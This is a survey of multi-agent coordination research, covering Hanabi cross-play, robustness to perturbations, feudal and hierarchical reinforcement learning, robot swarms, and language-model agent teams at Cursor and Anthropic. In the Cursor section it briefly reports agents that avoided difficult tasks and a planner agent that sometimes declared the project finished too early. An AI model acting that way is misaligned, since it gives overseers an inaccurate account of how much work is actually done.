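What agents learn depends partly on how much randomness the algorithm encourages. Many algorithms give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random, so that they continue to explore, and the entropy coefficient sets the size of that bonus. When Forkel and colleagues trained pairs with a simple policy-gradient method, pairs with a coefficient of up to 1.0 settled on one of the first two actions and received a reward of 2. With a coefficient of 1.2 or more, the pairs stopped favouring either action, which in the corridor means they waited.

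A robot earns more by picking a side, but only if its partner has picked the same one. Neither side of the corridor is better, so separately trained pairs may well choose differently. When a robot from a left-keeping pair meets one from a right-keeping pair, they earn −2.

### New partners

Pairing agents that never trained together directly tests whether they can adapt. Researchers call an agent's score with its training partners self-play, and its score with agents from a separate training run cross-play. Only the partner differs between the two, since the game and its rules stay the same.

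Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order, using hints about colour or rank. Hints are limited, so players who know each other can agree to give them extra meanings. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that agents learned many such conventions. In one pair of separately trained agents, one hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card". Agents trained with SAD, then a leading method for Hanabi, averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with separately trained SAD agents.

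Other-Play prevents conventions that depend on an arbitrary choice. In each training game, it relabels the colours at random for each agent separately, so "the fifth colour" has no fixed meaning that the two could agree on. More generally, let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. The method maximises

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\operatorname{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

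the average return when agent 1 meets relabelled versions of agent 2. In the corridor, the only relabelling swaps left and right. A pair that keeps left then earns 2 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 0, so Other-Play chooses to wait. Here waiting is a sensible decision, because the robots have no way to agree on a side with a stranger.

| Two-player Hanabi | With training partner | With separately trained partner |
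|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| IPPO, entropy coefficient 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| IPPO, entropy coefficient 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The first four rows are Hu and colleagues' results, and the last two are Forkel and colleagues'. The card-prediction task trains agents to predict whether a card is playable or safe to discard, which encourages them to rely on what the hints literally reveal.

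The SAD agents respond to every hint from a new partner, so they are not strictly following a script, but they interpret the hints using meanings they learned in training and don't revise these when the game starts to go wrong. In this case, their responses do more harm than a fixed plan would in the corridor, where two robots that always wait earn 1 with any partner.

A high cross-play score doesn't guarantee success with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, even though the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with separately trained copies of itself. Agents trained with the same algorithm may share habits that people don't have.

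The IPPO rows show how much can depend on a single setting. With a higher entropy coefficient, and agents that always take their most likely action after training, cross-play rose by 9 points while self-play fell by 0.03. A likely reason is that agents gain little from learning an elaborate code when their partner often acts at random. In five-player Hanabi, agents with a low coefficient averaged 0.32 with partners they had not trained with, while agents with a coefficient of 0.08 and a different network design averaged 23.59.

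Forkel and colleagues also prove that, in any Dec-POMDP, a high enough coefficient makes an idealised form of training reach the same joint policy from every starting point. The proof assumes exact calculations and infinitely small steps. An earlier version covered ordinary finite steps too, but they withdrew that part after finding an error.

That shared policy may be poor. In one example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or off as a signal, give up points to reveal the animal, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Pairs that agree on a code for the light earn 10, but if two pairs use opposite codes, their members earn −10 when matched with each other. If revealing the animal takes 3 points, agents trained with a suitably high coefficient learn to reveal it and earn 7. If it takes 8, revealing would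 still earn 2, but the agents end the game for 1 because Alice cannot count on a partner that acts so randomly to use the information. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

Real partners might also come from different developers, who implement the same method differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for Other-Play in the game Yokai. They created 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and discarded the 11 whose agents played poorly even with their own training partners. Agents from different training runs of the same implementation scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations scored 4.85. The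 implementation details therefore had almost no effect, though the test covered only one method in one game and only implementations that worked.

Other recent methods try to widen the range of partners that agents can handle. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that the usual approach, training with a varied set of partners, often fails to prepare agents for new ones. They block off parts of the environment during training so that agents meet many kinds of imperfect behaviour. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, train agents to estimate where a partner is when it is out of sight and how it tends to behave. Both papers report better results than earlier methods, including in tests with people. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*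 (2026) gives each agent a signal of where its partner is looking. This may help agents that have not trained together settle on the same object, but only if the partner can provide the signal.

### Perturbations after training

Conditions can also differ from those in training without a change of partner. Li, Mao and colleagues tested the 13 perturbations of observations, actions and environments on teams that had trained without any of them. The tasks came from simulations of pairs of robot hands, swarms of quadrotors, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. The researchers compared three algorithms, MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG, and varied 15 hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. The 82,620 experiments are the product of 34 configurations, 18 tasks, five random seeds and 27 test conditions (one undisturbed, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience).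 Most of the experiments are therefore repeated tests of the same trained teams.

Teams that cooperated better in normal conditions also tended to be more robust and resilient under mild perturbations, but this link weakened as perturbations did more damage. A developer who only maximises the team's score in normal conditions is therefore also preparing it for mild perturbations, but can't count on that preparation for severe ones.

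Robustness to one kind of perturbation also did not reliably predict robustness to another. A team that coped with errors in its actions might fail when its observations were wrong, and one that coped with small errors in every agent might fail when a single agent had a large error. Statistical tests by Li and colleagues show that correlations between different kinds of perturbation were significantly lower than correlations within a kind, but not that they were zero, so their description of such perturbations as uncorrelated is a little too strong.

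The differences between algorithms fit the claim about training conditions quite well. MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, and its teams coped better with perturbed actions than MAPPO and HAPPO teams did. MAPPO and HAPPO policies become more predictable as training goes on, and they coped better with perturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the persistent noise, though the algorithms also differ in other ways.

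They also describe one way policies fail to adapt. Two histories of observations that look similar may call for slightly different actions. A policy that has not learned to tell them apart responds to both the same way, so it may be unable to recover from an unusual position even after the perturbation has ended.

Better hyperparameters improved all three measures. Two of the most consistently useful choices were setting a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy and using Leaky ReLU as the activation function (the formula that each unit of a network applies to its input). Sharing one policy network among all the agents often made results worse, particularly where agents had different jobs. It also gives every agent the same weaknesses, much as shared software does in a swarm. Li and colleagues then tried the best settings for each task on ERNIE, a method designed to make policies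 robust.

| Average improvement from better hyperparameters | Standard algorithms | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 52.60% | 89.43% |
| Robustness | 34.78% | 65.83% |
| Resilience | 60.34% | 82.96% |

Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task using the same scores they then reported, so the gains for the standard algorithms are probably too high. The ERNIE results are better evidence because the settings came from other algorithms, though the tasks were the same. Early stopping, another recommended setting, saves the version of a policy with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience. To use it, a developer must already know which perturbations to test for, and policies selected this way have not been shown to handle perturbations nobody anticipated.

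Robustness also rose by less than cooperation. If both averages applied to a team that originally kept 60% of its undisturbed score during a perturbation, it would now keep about 53% (60 × 1.3478 ÷ 1.5260). The team would score higher during a perturbation than before, but would lose a larger share of its undisturbed score. The real averages combine many tasks, so the calculation shows only that a team's robustness, measured as a total score, can improve without the team becoming less sensitive to perturbations.

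There is good evidence that trained policies lose much of their performance outside their training conditions. None of these tests included a fixed script, though, so they can't show whether the trained teams had become as inflexible as one. The *SMACv2* experiments come closest, but they used the same kind of random starting conditions in training and testing. A direct comparison would require training a team, writing the best script for the same conditions, and applying the same perturbation to both. This comparison appears to be missing from the literature.

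### What robust training costs

The obvious remedy is to include perturbations in training. Much of this work prepares agents for the worst case in a chosen set *U*, which amounts to looking for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in U}\ J(\pi,u)$$

where *J*(π, *u*) is the expected return under perturbation *u*. The guarantee, where there is one, extends only to the perturbations in *U*. Li and colleagues point to M3DDPG, a method that trains agents to withstand small errors across the whole team, but whose agents fail when one of them has a large error. EIR-MAPPO trains agents to cope with teammates that act wrongly, and they remain vulnerable to false observations.

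Preparing for the worst case can also lower the score in normal conditions. In the two-door example, with a 40% chance of a blocked near door, robots that follow their own sensors score 6.84 when the sensors are clean and 4.44 when they are dusty. Robots that always go to the far door score 6 either way. Worst-case training that chooses between these two policies picks the far door. The robots then lose 0.84 on clean days and gain 1.56 on dusty ones, so the change raises their average score only if more than 35% of days are dusty. It also replaces an adaptive policy with a fixed script, which is the best choice for robots that cannot trust their sensors but would surprise a developer who expected robust training to make them more adaptable.

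Li and colleagues compare ERNIE under different hyperparameters, so their gains do not show how much performance an undisturbed team loses with ERNIE compared with ordinary training. The loss from preparing agents for new partners is easier to see, because researchers routinely report both self-play and cross-play scores.

| Change in training | With training partners | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
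| Corridor: from picking a side to waiting | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Cat or dog: from a code to revealing at a cost of 3 | 10 → 7 | 0 → 7 |
| Three-player Hanabi: from Other-Play to Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 23.98 → 20.52 | 17.36 → 20.41 |
| Three-player Hanabi: from a low to a higher entropy coefficient | 24.76 → 24.66 | 3.57 → 24.55 |

In the corridor and the cat-or-dog game, the average score with strangers is 0 because half of them have learned the opposite convention. Agents can only do better in these games by using an arbitrary code, so the lower score with strangers is unavoidable. A robot in the corridor should therefore pick a side if it will meet its own training partners more than half the time, and otherwise wait.

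The results differ in three-player Hanabi. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents in levels, and those at level 1 use no conventions. They scored almost the same with strangers as with their training partners, but in self-play they scored about 3.5 points lower than Other-Play agents. Four years later, Forkel and colleagues' agents did better with both strangers and training partners and lost 0.10 points in self-play, although the low- and high-coefficient agents in that row of the table also had somewhat different networks. Most of the earlier loss therefore came from the training method rather than the game.

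A single policy trained for many partners can also become a compromise that suits none of them very well. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. Each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, using a code that differs from one Alice to another. Bob gains a point for guessing the number, loses one for a wrong guess, and gets nothing if he passes. The number is then revealed.

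A Bob who knows nothing about the code and never learns it can do no better than pass every time, for a total of 0. If he instead passes whenever he sees a new signal, remembers what it meant and guesses correctly from then on, he averages about 12 points, provided Alice always uses a different signal for each number. The best policy is therefore highly adaptive, but its rule never has to change because Bob adapts only through his memory of earlier rounds. However, when Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with a growing pool of Alices, he increasingly settled on a general strategy that did not adapt to the Alice he was playing with.

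Their alternative is to train several specialists and choose between them during the game. To measure how similar two training pairs are, they have the pairs swap partners and divide the average score of the mixed pairs by that of the original pairs. A value near 1 means the agents do almost as well after the swap. The method groups similar pairs and trains one specialist for each group. At run time, another network infers what the new partner intends to do, and the agent uses the specialist for the group the partner most resembles. In the signalling game, this method did about as well as a single Bob when the pool was small and better when it was large. It also beat a single policy in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

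As in some hierarchies, the specialists stay fixed, but the agent can change which one it uses. This lets it adapt to a new partner while losing less performance with familiar ones, provided it recognises what kind of partner it has. A partner unlike any in training would still be a problem, because the agent would have to use a specialist trained for a different kind of partner.

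## Hierarchies that fix goals and leave the means open

A hierarchy divides a group's decisions between two levels, much as an agent that switches between fixed specialists divides its own. The upper level sets goals or limits, and the lower level chooses how to meet them. For example, a warehouse dispatcher might tell robot 12 to bring shelf 40 to station 3 by 9:10 and to stay out of aisle 6, but let the robot choose its own route. The robot reports back when it has delivered the shelf or finds the way blocked. The dispatcher revises its goals every few minutes, while the robot revises its route every second.

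A hierarchy doesn't need a central planner. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), every agent has its own upper and lower levels. At fixed intervals, the upper-level policy picks a nearby target position, and a lower-level controller that enforces safety limits drives the agent there. The Kiva warehouses, by contrast, put the upper level in one central program and the lower level in each robot's software.

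### Slow levels above fast ones

If a person steps into the aisle, robot 12 has to brake at once, but it still has to bring shelf 40 to station 3. If the customer cancels the order, that goal is wrong, and the robot can't correct it by driving well. The upper level can be slow if the lower level handles frequent disturbances and only rare ones change the goal.

Suppose the dispatcher sends new goals every *T* minutes, and events that make a robot's goal wrong occur at random, once every *m* minutes on average. A goal that is right when the robot receives it stays right until the first such event. The robot then has the right goal for this share of the time:

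$$\frac{m}{T}\left(1-e^{-T/m}\right)$$

If the dispatcher needs *d* minutes to collect reports and compute, its goals are *d* minutes out of date when they arrive, which multiplies the share by *e*<sup>−*d*/*m*</sup>.

| Average time between events | New goals every 10 minutes, no delay | Every 10 minutes, 2-minute delay | Constant revision, 2-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 95% | 93% | 98% |
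| 10 minutes | 63% | 52% | 82% |
| 2 minutes | 20% | 7% | 37% |

More frequent revision helps but cannot make up for the delay. When events come every two minutes, they outpace the dispatcher's ability to respond, so a robot that follows its orders exactly will spend most of the day on the wrong job even if the dispatcher never stops revising.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises against always making upper-level decisions at fixed intervals in robotics. In *HM3D-M3* (2026), a benchmark in which several simulated agents search for objects, a central program reassigns the agents whenever one finds an object or becomes idle, or when a new candidate appears. An agent that passes an object assigned to another agent can still claim it. Responding to events removes the wait for the next scheduled revision, but computing the new assignments still takes time.

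Broader goals also stay valid for longer. "Keep station 3 supplied" still applies after an order is cancelled, unlike "bring shelf 40", but the robot then needs enough information to choose a shelf. A goal can also have an expiry time, after which the robot follows a local rule. In the two-door example, a fallback of this kind kept most of the benefit of central orders when links failed.

### Managers and workers with separate rewards

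Both levels can learn by trial and error if the designer decides what to reward each one for. In the extreme scheme described in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), each manager rewards the sub-manager below it for carrying out its orders, even if the orders were a mistake. A sub-manager that disobeys earns nothing, even if it happens to achieve the manager's own goal. The sub-manager does not know what task its manager has received, and the manager learns only whether the sub-manager succeeded and at what cost.

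Dayan and Hinton tested this on a single agent that had to find a goal in a maze of 32 × 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, with a manager for every area. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area, or a search of the current one, but only the lowest level moved the agent.

At first the feudal learner was slower than an ordinary one because it wasted many moves on orders that were impossible to carry out, but later it found the goal in far fewer steps. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the feudal learner was slow to stop searching the old place. After that it explored efficiently, because what its lower levels had learned about getting from one area to another still applied. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune either learner.

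*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) brought the idea to neural networks. The manager's goal is a direction in which the worker should change the agent's state. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), the training algorithm compares this direction with the change that followed, and the manager learns to favour changes that led to better results than it had predicted. The manager has its own training signal because, if the worker's errors trained both levels, the goals would lose their meaning and become internal variables of one big network.

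The worker's training combines the reward for following the goal with the reward from the environment, so the design is less strictly feudal than the original. The two levels can also use different discount factors. With a factor of 0.95, a reward 50 steps away keeps 8% of its weight, and with 0.99 it keeps 61%. A worker with a lower factor can therefore focus on the next few moves while the manager plans much further ahead.

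*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies this to a team by making one agent the manager and the others its workers. The manager sends messages that set what the workers are rewarded for, such as approaching a particular object. Each worker can calculate this reward from its own observations.

Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need to design such rewards by hand. Their method, HiMPo, can have three levels. A top manager sends goals to sub-managers every *Kα* timesteps, sub-managers send goals to workers every *α* timesteps, and workers act at every timestep. Workers and sub-managers also exchange messages with neighbours at their own level. The top manager's reward for a goal is the average that the workers under that sub-manager earn while the goal lasts.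 The lower levels are rewarded as follows, where *A* is the advantage, roughly how much better a goal turned out than its sender's critic predicted:

$$r_{\text{sub-manager}}=\frac{A_{\text{manager}}}{K}+\text{worker's earnings over }\alpha\text{ steps},\qquad r_{\text{worker}}=\frac{A_{\text{sub-manager}}}{\alpha}$$

Suppose *K* is 2 and *α* is 5, and a group does 4 better than the top manager expected. Each goal the sub-manager sent in that time earns it 2, plus whatever the worker given that goal collected. If one of those goals turned out 5 better than the sub-manager expected, each of the worker's five actions earns 1. The worker never receives the environment's reward directly.

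Marzi and colleagues prove that increasing one level's reward also increases the reward the agents get from the task itself, provided the other levels stay fixed. For the lower levels, the proof also requires that future rewards are discounted only slightly and that goals don't last too long. In practice, they train all the levels at once, so the other levels don't stay fixed.

The main experiments used two tasks. In a foraging task, ten agents can consume resources for their own benefit or deliver them to a fixed place, which prolongs the episode for everyone. In a sampling task, robots earn rewards for visiting new cells, with larger rewards in some areas.

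| Average return | Foraging, easy | Foraging, medium | Foraging, hard | Sampling, 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiMPo | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 | 121 |
| Workers get both rewards | 1,682 | 768 | 381 | 117 |
| Workers get only the environment's reward | 565 | 446 | 375 | 117 |

Hiding the environment's reward helped a lot in hard foraging, where every other method in the comparison learned behaviour that served individual agents. It made almost no difference in sampling, and in easy foraging the workers that received both rewards had the highest average. Reward hiding seems to help mainly when an agent can gain by neglecting the group.

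Another experiment changed only whether the hierarchy could adapt. In the sampling task, HiMPo normally reassigns robots to sub-managers as they move. When Marzi and colleagues fixed these assignments at the start of each episode, the average return fell from 66 to 51 with three robots, from 102 to 80 with five, and from 121 to 82 with seven. A simpler hierarchy, with one manager over all seven robots, scored 96. Each average comes from only six training runs, but the return fell at all three team sizes. Sending new goals every few steps did not make up for outdated assignments. HiMPo still sends goals at fixed intervals, and Marzi and colleagues leave event-triggered goals for future work.

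### Swarms that choose a leader

The hierarchy can also form and repair itself while the robots work. In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) built such a system from small drones and wheeled robots that communicate only with nearby robots. The robots choose a leader, called the brain.

1. Each robot starts as the brain of a group of one, with its own copy of the mission program and a target formation.
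2. When two robots from different groups meet, each tries to recruit the other. They compare a number called quality, which is random unless the mission defines it.
3. The robot from the group with the lower number becomes the other's child, and brings any robots below it along. The result is a tree with one brain at the top.
4. Children send information from their sensors up the tree, and parents send movement instructions down. A robot near an obstacle combines these instructions with its own directions for avoiding it.
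5. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over and continues the same mission. A robot that loses its parent becomes the brain of its own branch until another group recruits it.

In one mission, the robots came to a wall with two openings. A robot that learned of both sides of an opening left its parent and set its own quality value according to the opening's width. The group then reorganised around the robot that had first detected the wider opening, and this robot led the others through.

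Zhu and colleagues ran four kinds of mission, each with at least five trials using eight real robots and 50 simulated trials using up to 65 robots. The robots completed every trial. The researchers mainly measured the robots' average distance from their final positions. They compared this with the smallest distance possible if every robot had moved there in a straight line at full speed.

They also switched robots off during the missions. In trials with real robots, the others continued as long as at least one drone and one ground robot still worked. Losing a drone could cut off the ground robots below it, which relied on the drones' cameras for vision. In simulations of 65 robots, each had about a one-third or two-thirds chance of failing, and the survivors that were not stuck reorganised in all 100 trials. When every robot lost vision or communications for 30 seconds, the group re-formed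 afterwards and never left more than three robots behind. The position error rose after these failures but returned to a low level by the end of the mission, which is good evidence of resilience to temporary failures.

Simulated groups of up to 125 robots always formed within the time limit, but about 5% of trials failed with 125 to 220 robots, and about 20% failed with more. The trials measured error against a theoretical minimum, not against a flat swarm or a team with a fixed leader, so they show that an elected hierarchy works but not how much better it is than those alternatives.

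### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, tried several ways of coordinating language-model agents on large programming projects. The main project was a web browser written from scratch. Wilson Lin, a Cursor employee, described the results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 and gave a longer account in *Towards self-driving codebases*, which Cursor published on 5 February.

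In an early version, one agent planned the work as a dependency graph, and Lin started other agents by hand to do the parts in parallel. The agents got more done, but the results were not much better because they couldn't communicate with each other or comment on the project as a whole.

| Arrangement | What happened, according to Lin |
|---|---|
| Equal agents claim tasks in a shared file, with locks | Twenty agents did the work of two or three |
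| Equal agents, without locks | Fewer delays, but the agents avoided difficult tasks |
| A planner writes the plan, an executor hands out tasks, and a judge decides whether to run another round | Better coordination, but rigid |
| One agent plans and supervises continuously | Flexible, but overloaded |
| Planners create other planners and give tasks to workers, who report back | Ran for a week without intervention |

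A lock lets only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, so the others spent most of their time waiting. Without locks, agents could read the file freely, and an update failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. But the agents kept making small, safe changes, and none took charge of a hard problem from start to finish.

Separating planners from workers fixed much of this. But in the version where the planner wrote the plan up front, the slowest worker held up everyone else. New problems also emerged after the planner had finished, and some agents kept working in a counterproductive direction until the next round. Cursor then combined the planner and the executor into one agent that could change its plan at any time. This agent had to explore, plan, supervise, review and merge code all at once. It sometimes stopped launching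 workers, did the coding itself or declared the project finished too early.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a new planner, which can divide its part again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, then sends the planner that requested the work a report of its results, concerns and any departures from the plan. The planner can then revise its next tasks, even if it had judged its work finished. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 changes to the code an hour.

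Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. Requiring perfect code before every change was saved also caused delays. One small error could stop the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. The final version tolerates a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests fixing them before release.

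These posts are a vendor's reports on its own product, and they include no controlled comparisons. Cursor changed the models and the instructions as well as the arrangement of agents, and Lin writes that the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. The number of saved changes is weak evidence of whether the browser works well. Even the best-known figure is imprecise, since the February post says the twenty agents produced only as much as one to three would. The posts are more useful as a description of how each design failed.

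### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a simpler hierarchy for searching the web. A lead agent, or orchestrator, divides a question into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines what they find. It saves its plan outside its working memory, waits for a batch of subagents to report, and then decides whether to change its strategy and start more.

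Each subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Early instructions were too short. After one request to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The lead agent also used to create too many subagents, up to 50 for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules about how much effort to put into each type of question.

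On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. But such teams use about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many. At the same price per token, a team therefore costs nearly four times as much as a single agent. On a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may come from using more tokens. Only a comparison at equal cost could show what the hierarchy adds.

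The lead agent could not redirect subagents that were already running, so it could not correct one on the wrong track until the whole batch had finished. One slow subagent could also hold up the whole system. In June 2025, Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for such teams because it offered fewer tasks that agents could do in parallel. Cursor's experiments half a year later, with newer models, suggest that the poor fit was partly due to the limits of agents at the time.

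### Objections to hierarchies

A hierarchy can stop working when its top level fails. Robots can elect a new leader when one drops out, and Anthropic's system can use saved plans and checkpoints to resume after an error, but both remedies require somebody or something to notice the failure. In Zhu and colleagues' swarms, a replacement takes over when the brain disappears, but a brain that stays connected and gives bad directions may keep its position. The failure tests covered missing robots and lost signals, but not false instructions.

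Reports also leave out details that a manager may need. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, an upper-level manager is told which quarter the agent is in but not where in that quarter. If a wall divides the quarter, an order to go east might be easy to carry out from one side and impossible from the other, and the manager cannot tell the two cases apart. Dayan and Hinton concede that this can make a task insoluble. But a manager that received every detail would face a problem as large as the original one, and would lose the speed that justified the hierarchy.

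Designers can instead keep the details available without sending them all up the hierarchy. Anthropic recommends that subagents save their full results in files and pass the lead agent a reference, so that repeated summaries don't lose information. Agents at the same level also need to share information. In later Cursor experiments, two planners sometimes built the same thing in different ways without knowing it, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared design documents and link the code to those documents.

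The most serious objection is that obedient lower-level agents will carry out a goal very well even when it is wrong. Cursor's first simple browser had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, and Lin blames the initial instructions, which the agents had followed exactly. Agents also spent their effort on obscure features that hardly anyone uses when they were told vaguely to implement the web's specifications.

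Dayan and Hinton defend obedience on the grounds that workers learn useful skills even from mistaken orders, and can apply them once the orders improve. This is convincing for a maze, where a mistaken order wastes a few steps, but less so when it means rebuilding a browser. Workers on such a project need to be able to object, as Cursor's do in their reports. But if they are free to ignore orders, a manager cannot tell whether a poor result came from the goal or from the way they pursued it. The same problem arises if workers obey but lack the skill to reach the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a manager trained over unreliable workers may learn strange ways of compensating for them, and recommends testing whether the workers can reach their goals before blaming the manager.

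## Who assigns the work in teams of language-model agents

Anthropic's lead agent and Cursor's planners assign tasks to other agents, but neither company published a controlled comparison with agents that choose their own. Researchers have run several such comparisons. Some found that teams do better when agents are assigned tasks, and others found the opposite. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "centralised", which means a list of assignments fixed before the start in one study and an agent that gives orders throughout the job in another.

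### How much a team can speed up a job

Some jobs gain little from extra agents, whoever divides the work, because most steps have to wait for earlier ones. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer engineering, gives the limit. If *p* is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel and *s* is the number of agents, the greatest possible speedup is

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

The denominator is the team's time as a fraction of one agent's time. The serial part, 1 − *p*, takes as long as it would with one agent, and the parallel part takes 1/*s* as long. The formula leaves out the time agents spend dividing the work and talking to each other, so real teams are usually slower than it predicts.

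| Share of the work that is parallel | Limit with 5 agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.57 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law at these three values of *p*. Their teams had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The agents wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed simulated data or drew an image in code. Each job had 20 subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain and the other 10 were independent. In the most serial version, 16 depended on one another.

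In the first experiment, the researchers assigned every subtask to an agent before work started. Parallel jobs gained the most from extra agents and serial jobs gained almost nothing, as the law predicts. Even on parallel jobs, the teams overall fell well short of the limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short.

### Assigned tasks and claimed tasks

In the second experiment, the agents claimed subtasks themselves and sent messages to coordinate.

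| Median | Assigned beforehand | Claimed by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Straggler gap | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means the team took longer than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other's work. They also replaced files a teammate had written earlier, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on. In many rounds they exchanged messages without completing anything. Larger teams of this kind used more tokens but were no faster.

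The straggler gap is the difference between the slowest agent's time in a round and the average. Agents that claim their own work can narrow this gap, because a fast agent can take a subtask that a slow one has not reached. Suppose four agents share 20 independent subtasks, and three of them need one minute per subtask while the fourth needs three. If each agent is assigned five subtasks, the team finishes after 15 minutes because it has to wait for the slow agent. If they take subtasks from a common list, the fast agents do six each, the slow one does two, and the team finishes after six minutes.

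This doesn't help with a chain of subtasks, because no agent can start a subtask before the previous one is finished. When the researchers assigned the work beforehand, the median gap was 3.91 seconds on mixed jobs and 1.73 seconds on parallel ones. The self-assigning teams waited less, but the time they saved didn't make up for their conflicts.

In this study, "centralised" means only that the assignments were fixed, and no orchestrator took part. The researchers knew every dependency when they divided the work, and dividing it took none of the team's time. Like the drone show and the reacting robots, the two experiments differ in both who decides and when. They show that a good assignment made in advance beats improvised self-assignment when all the parts of a job are known, but not how a dispatcher that reassigned subtasks during the job would have compared with either.

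On serial jobs, even teams with preassigned tasks used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

### Orchestrators at equal cost

Anthropic's research system left open how much of a team's advantage comes from spending more tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same total budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The current version of the paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one of nine models, one of six benchmarks and one of these five arrangements:

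- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work in parallel, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and can give new orders in the next round.
- In the decentralised arrangement, all the agents exchange messages in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets agents message each other.

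The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with two kinds of team. On Finance-Agent, for example, +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
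| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Kim and colleagues use the agents' logs to explain the extremes. In a merger analysis, one agent can study the regulatory news, another the company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the work of a third agent was necessary.

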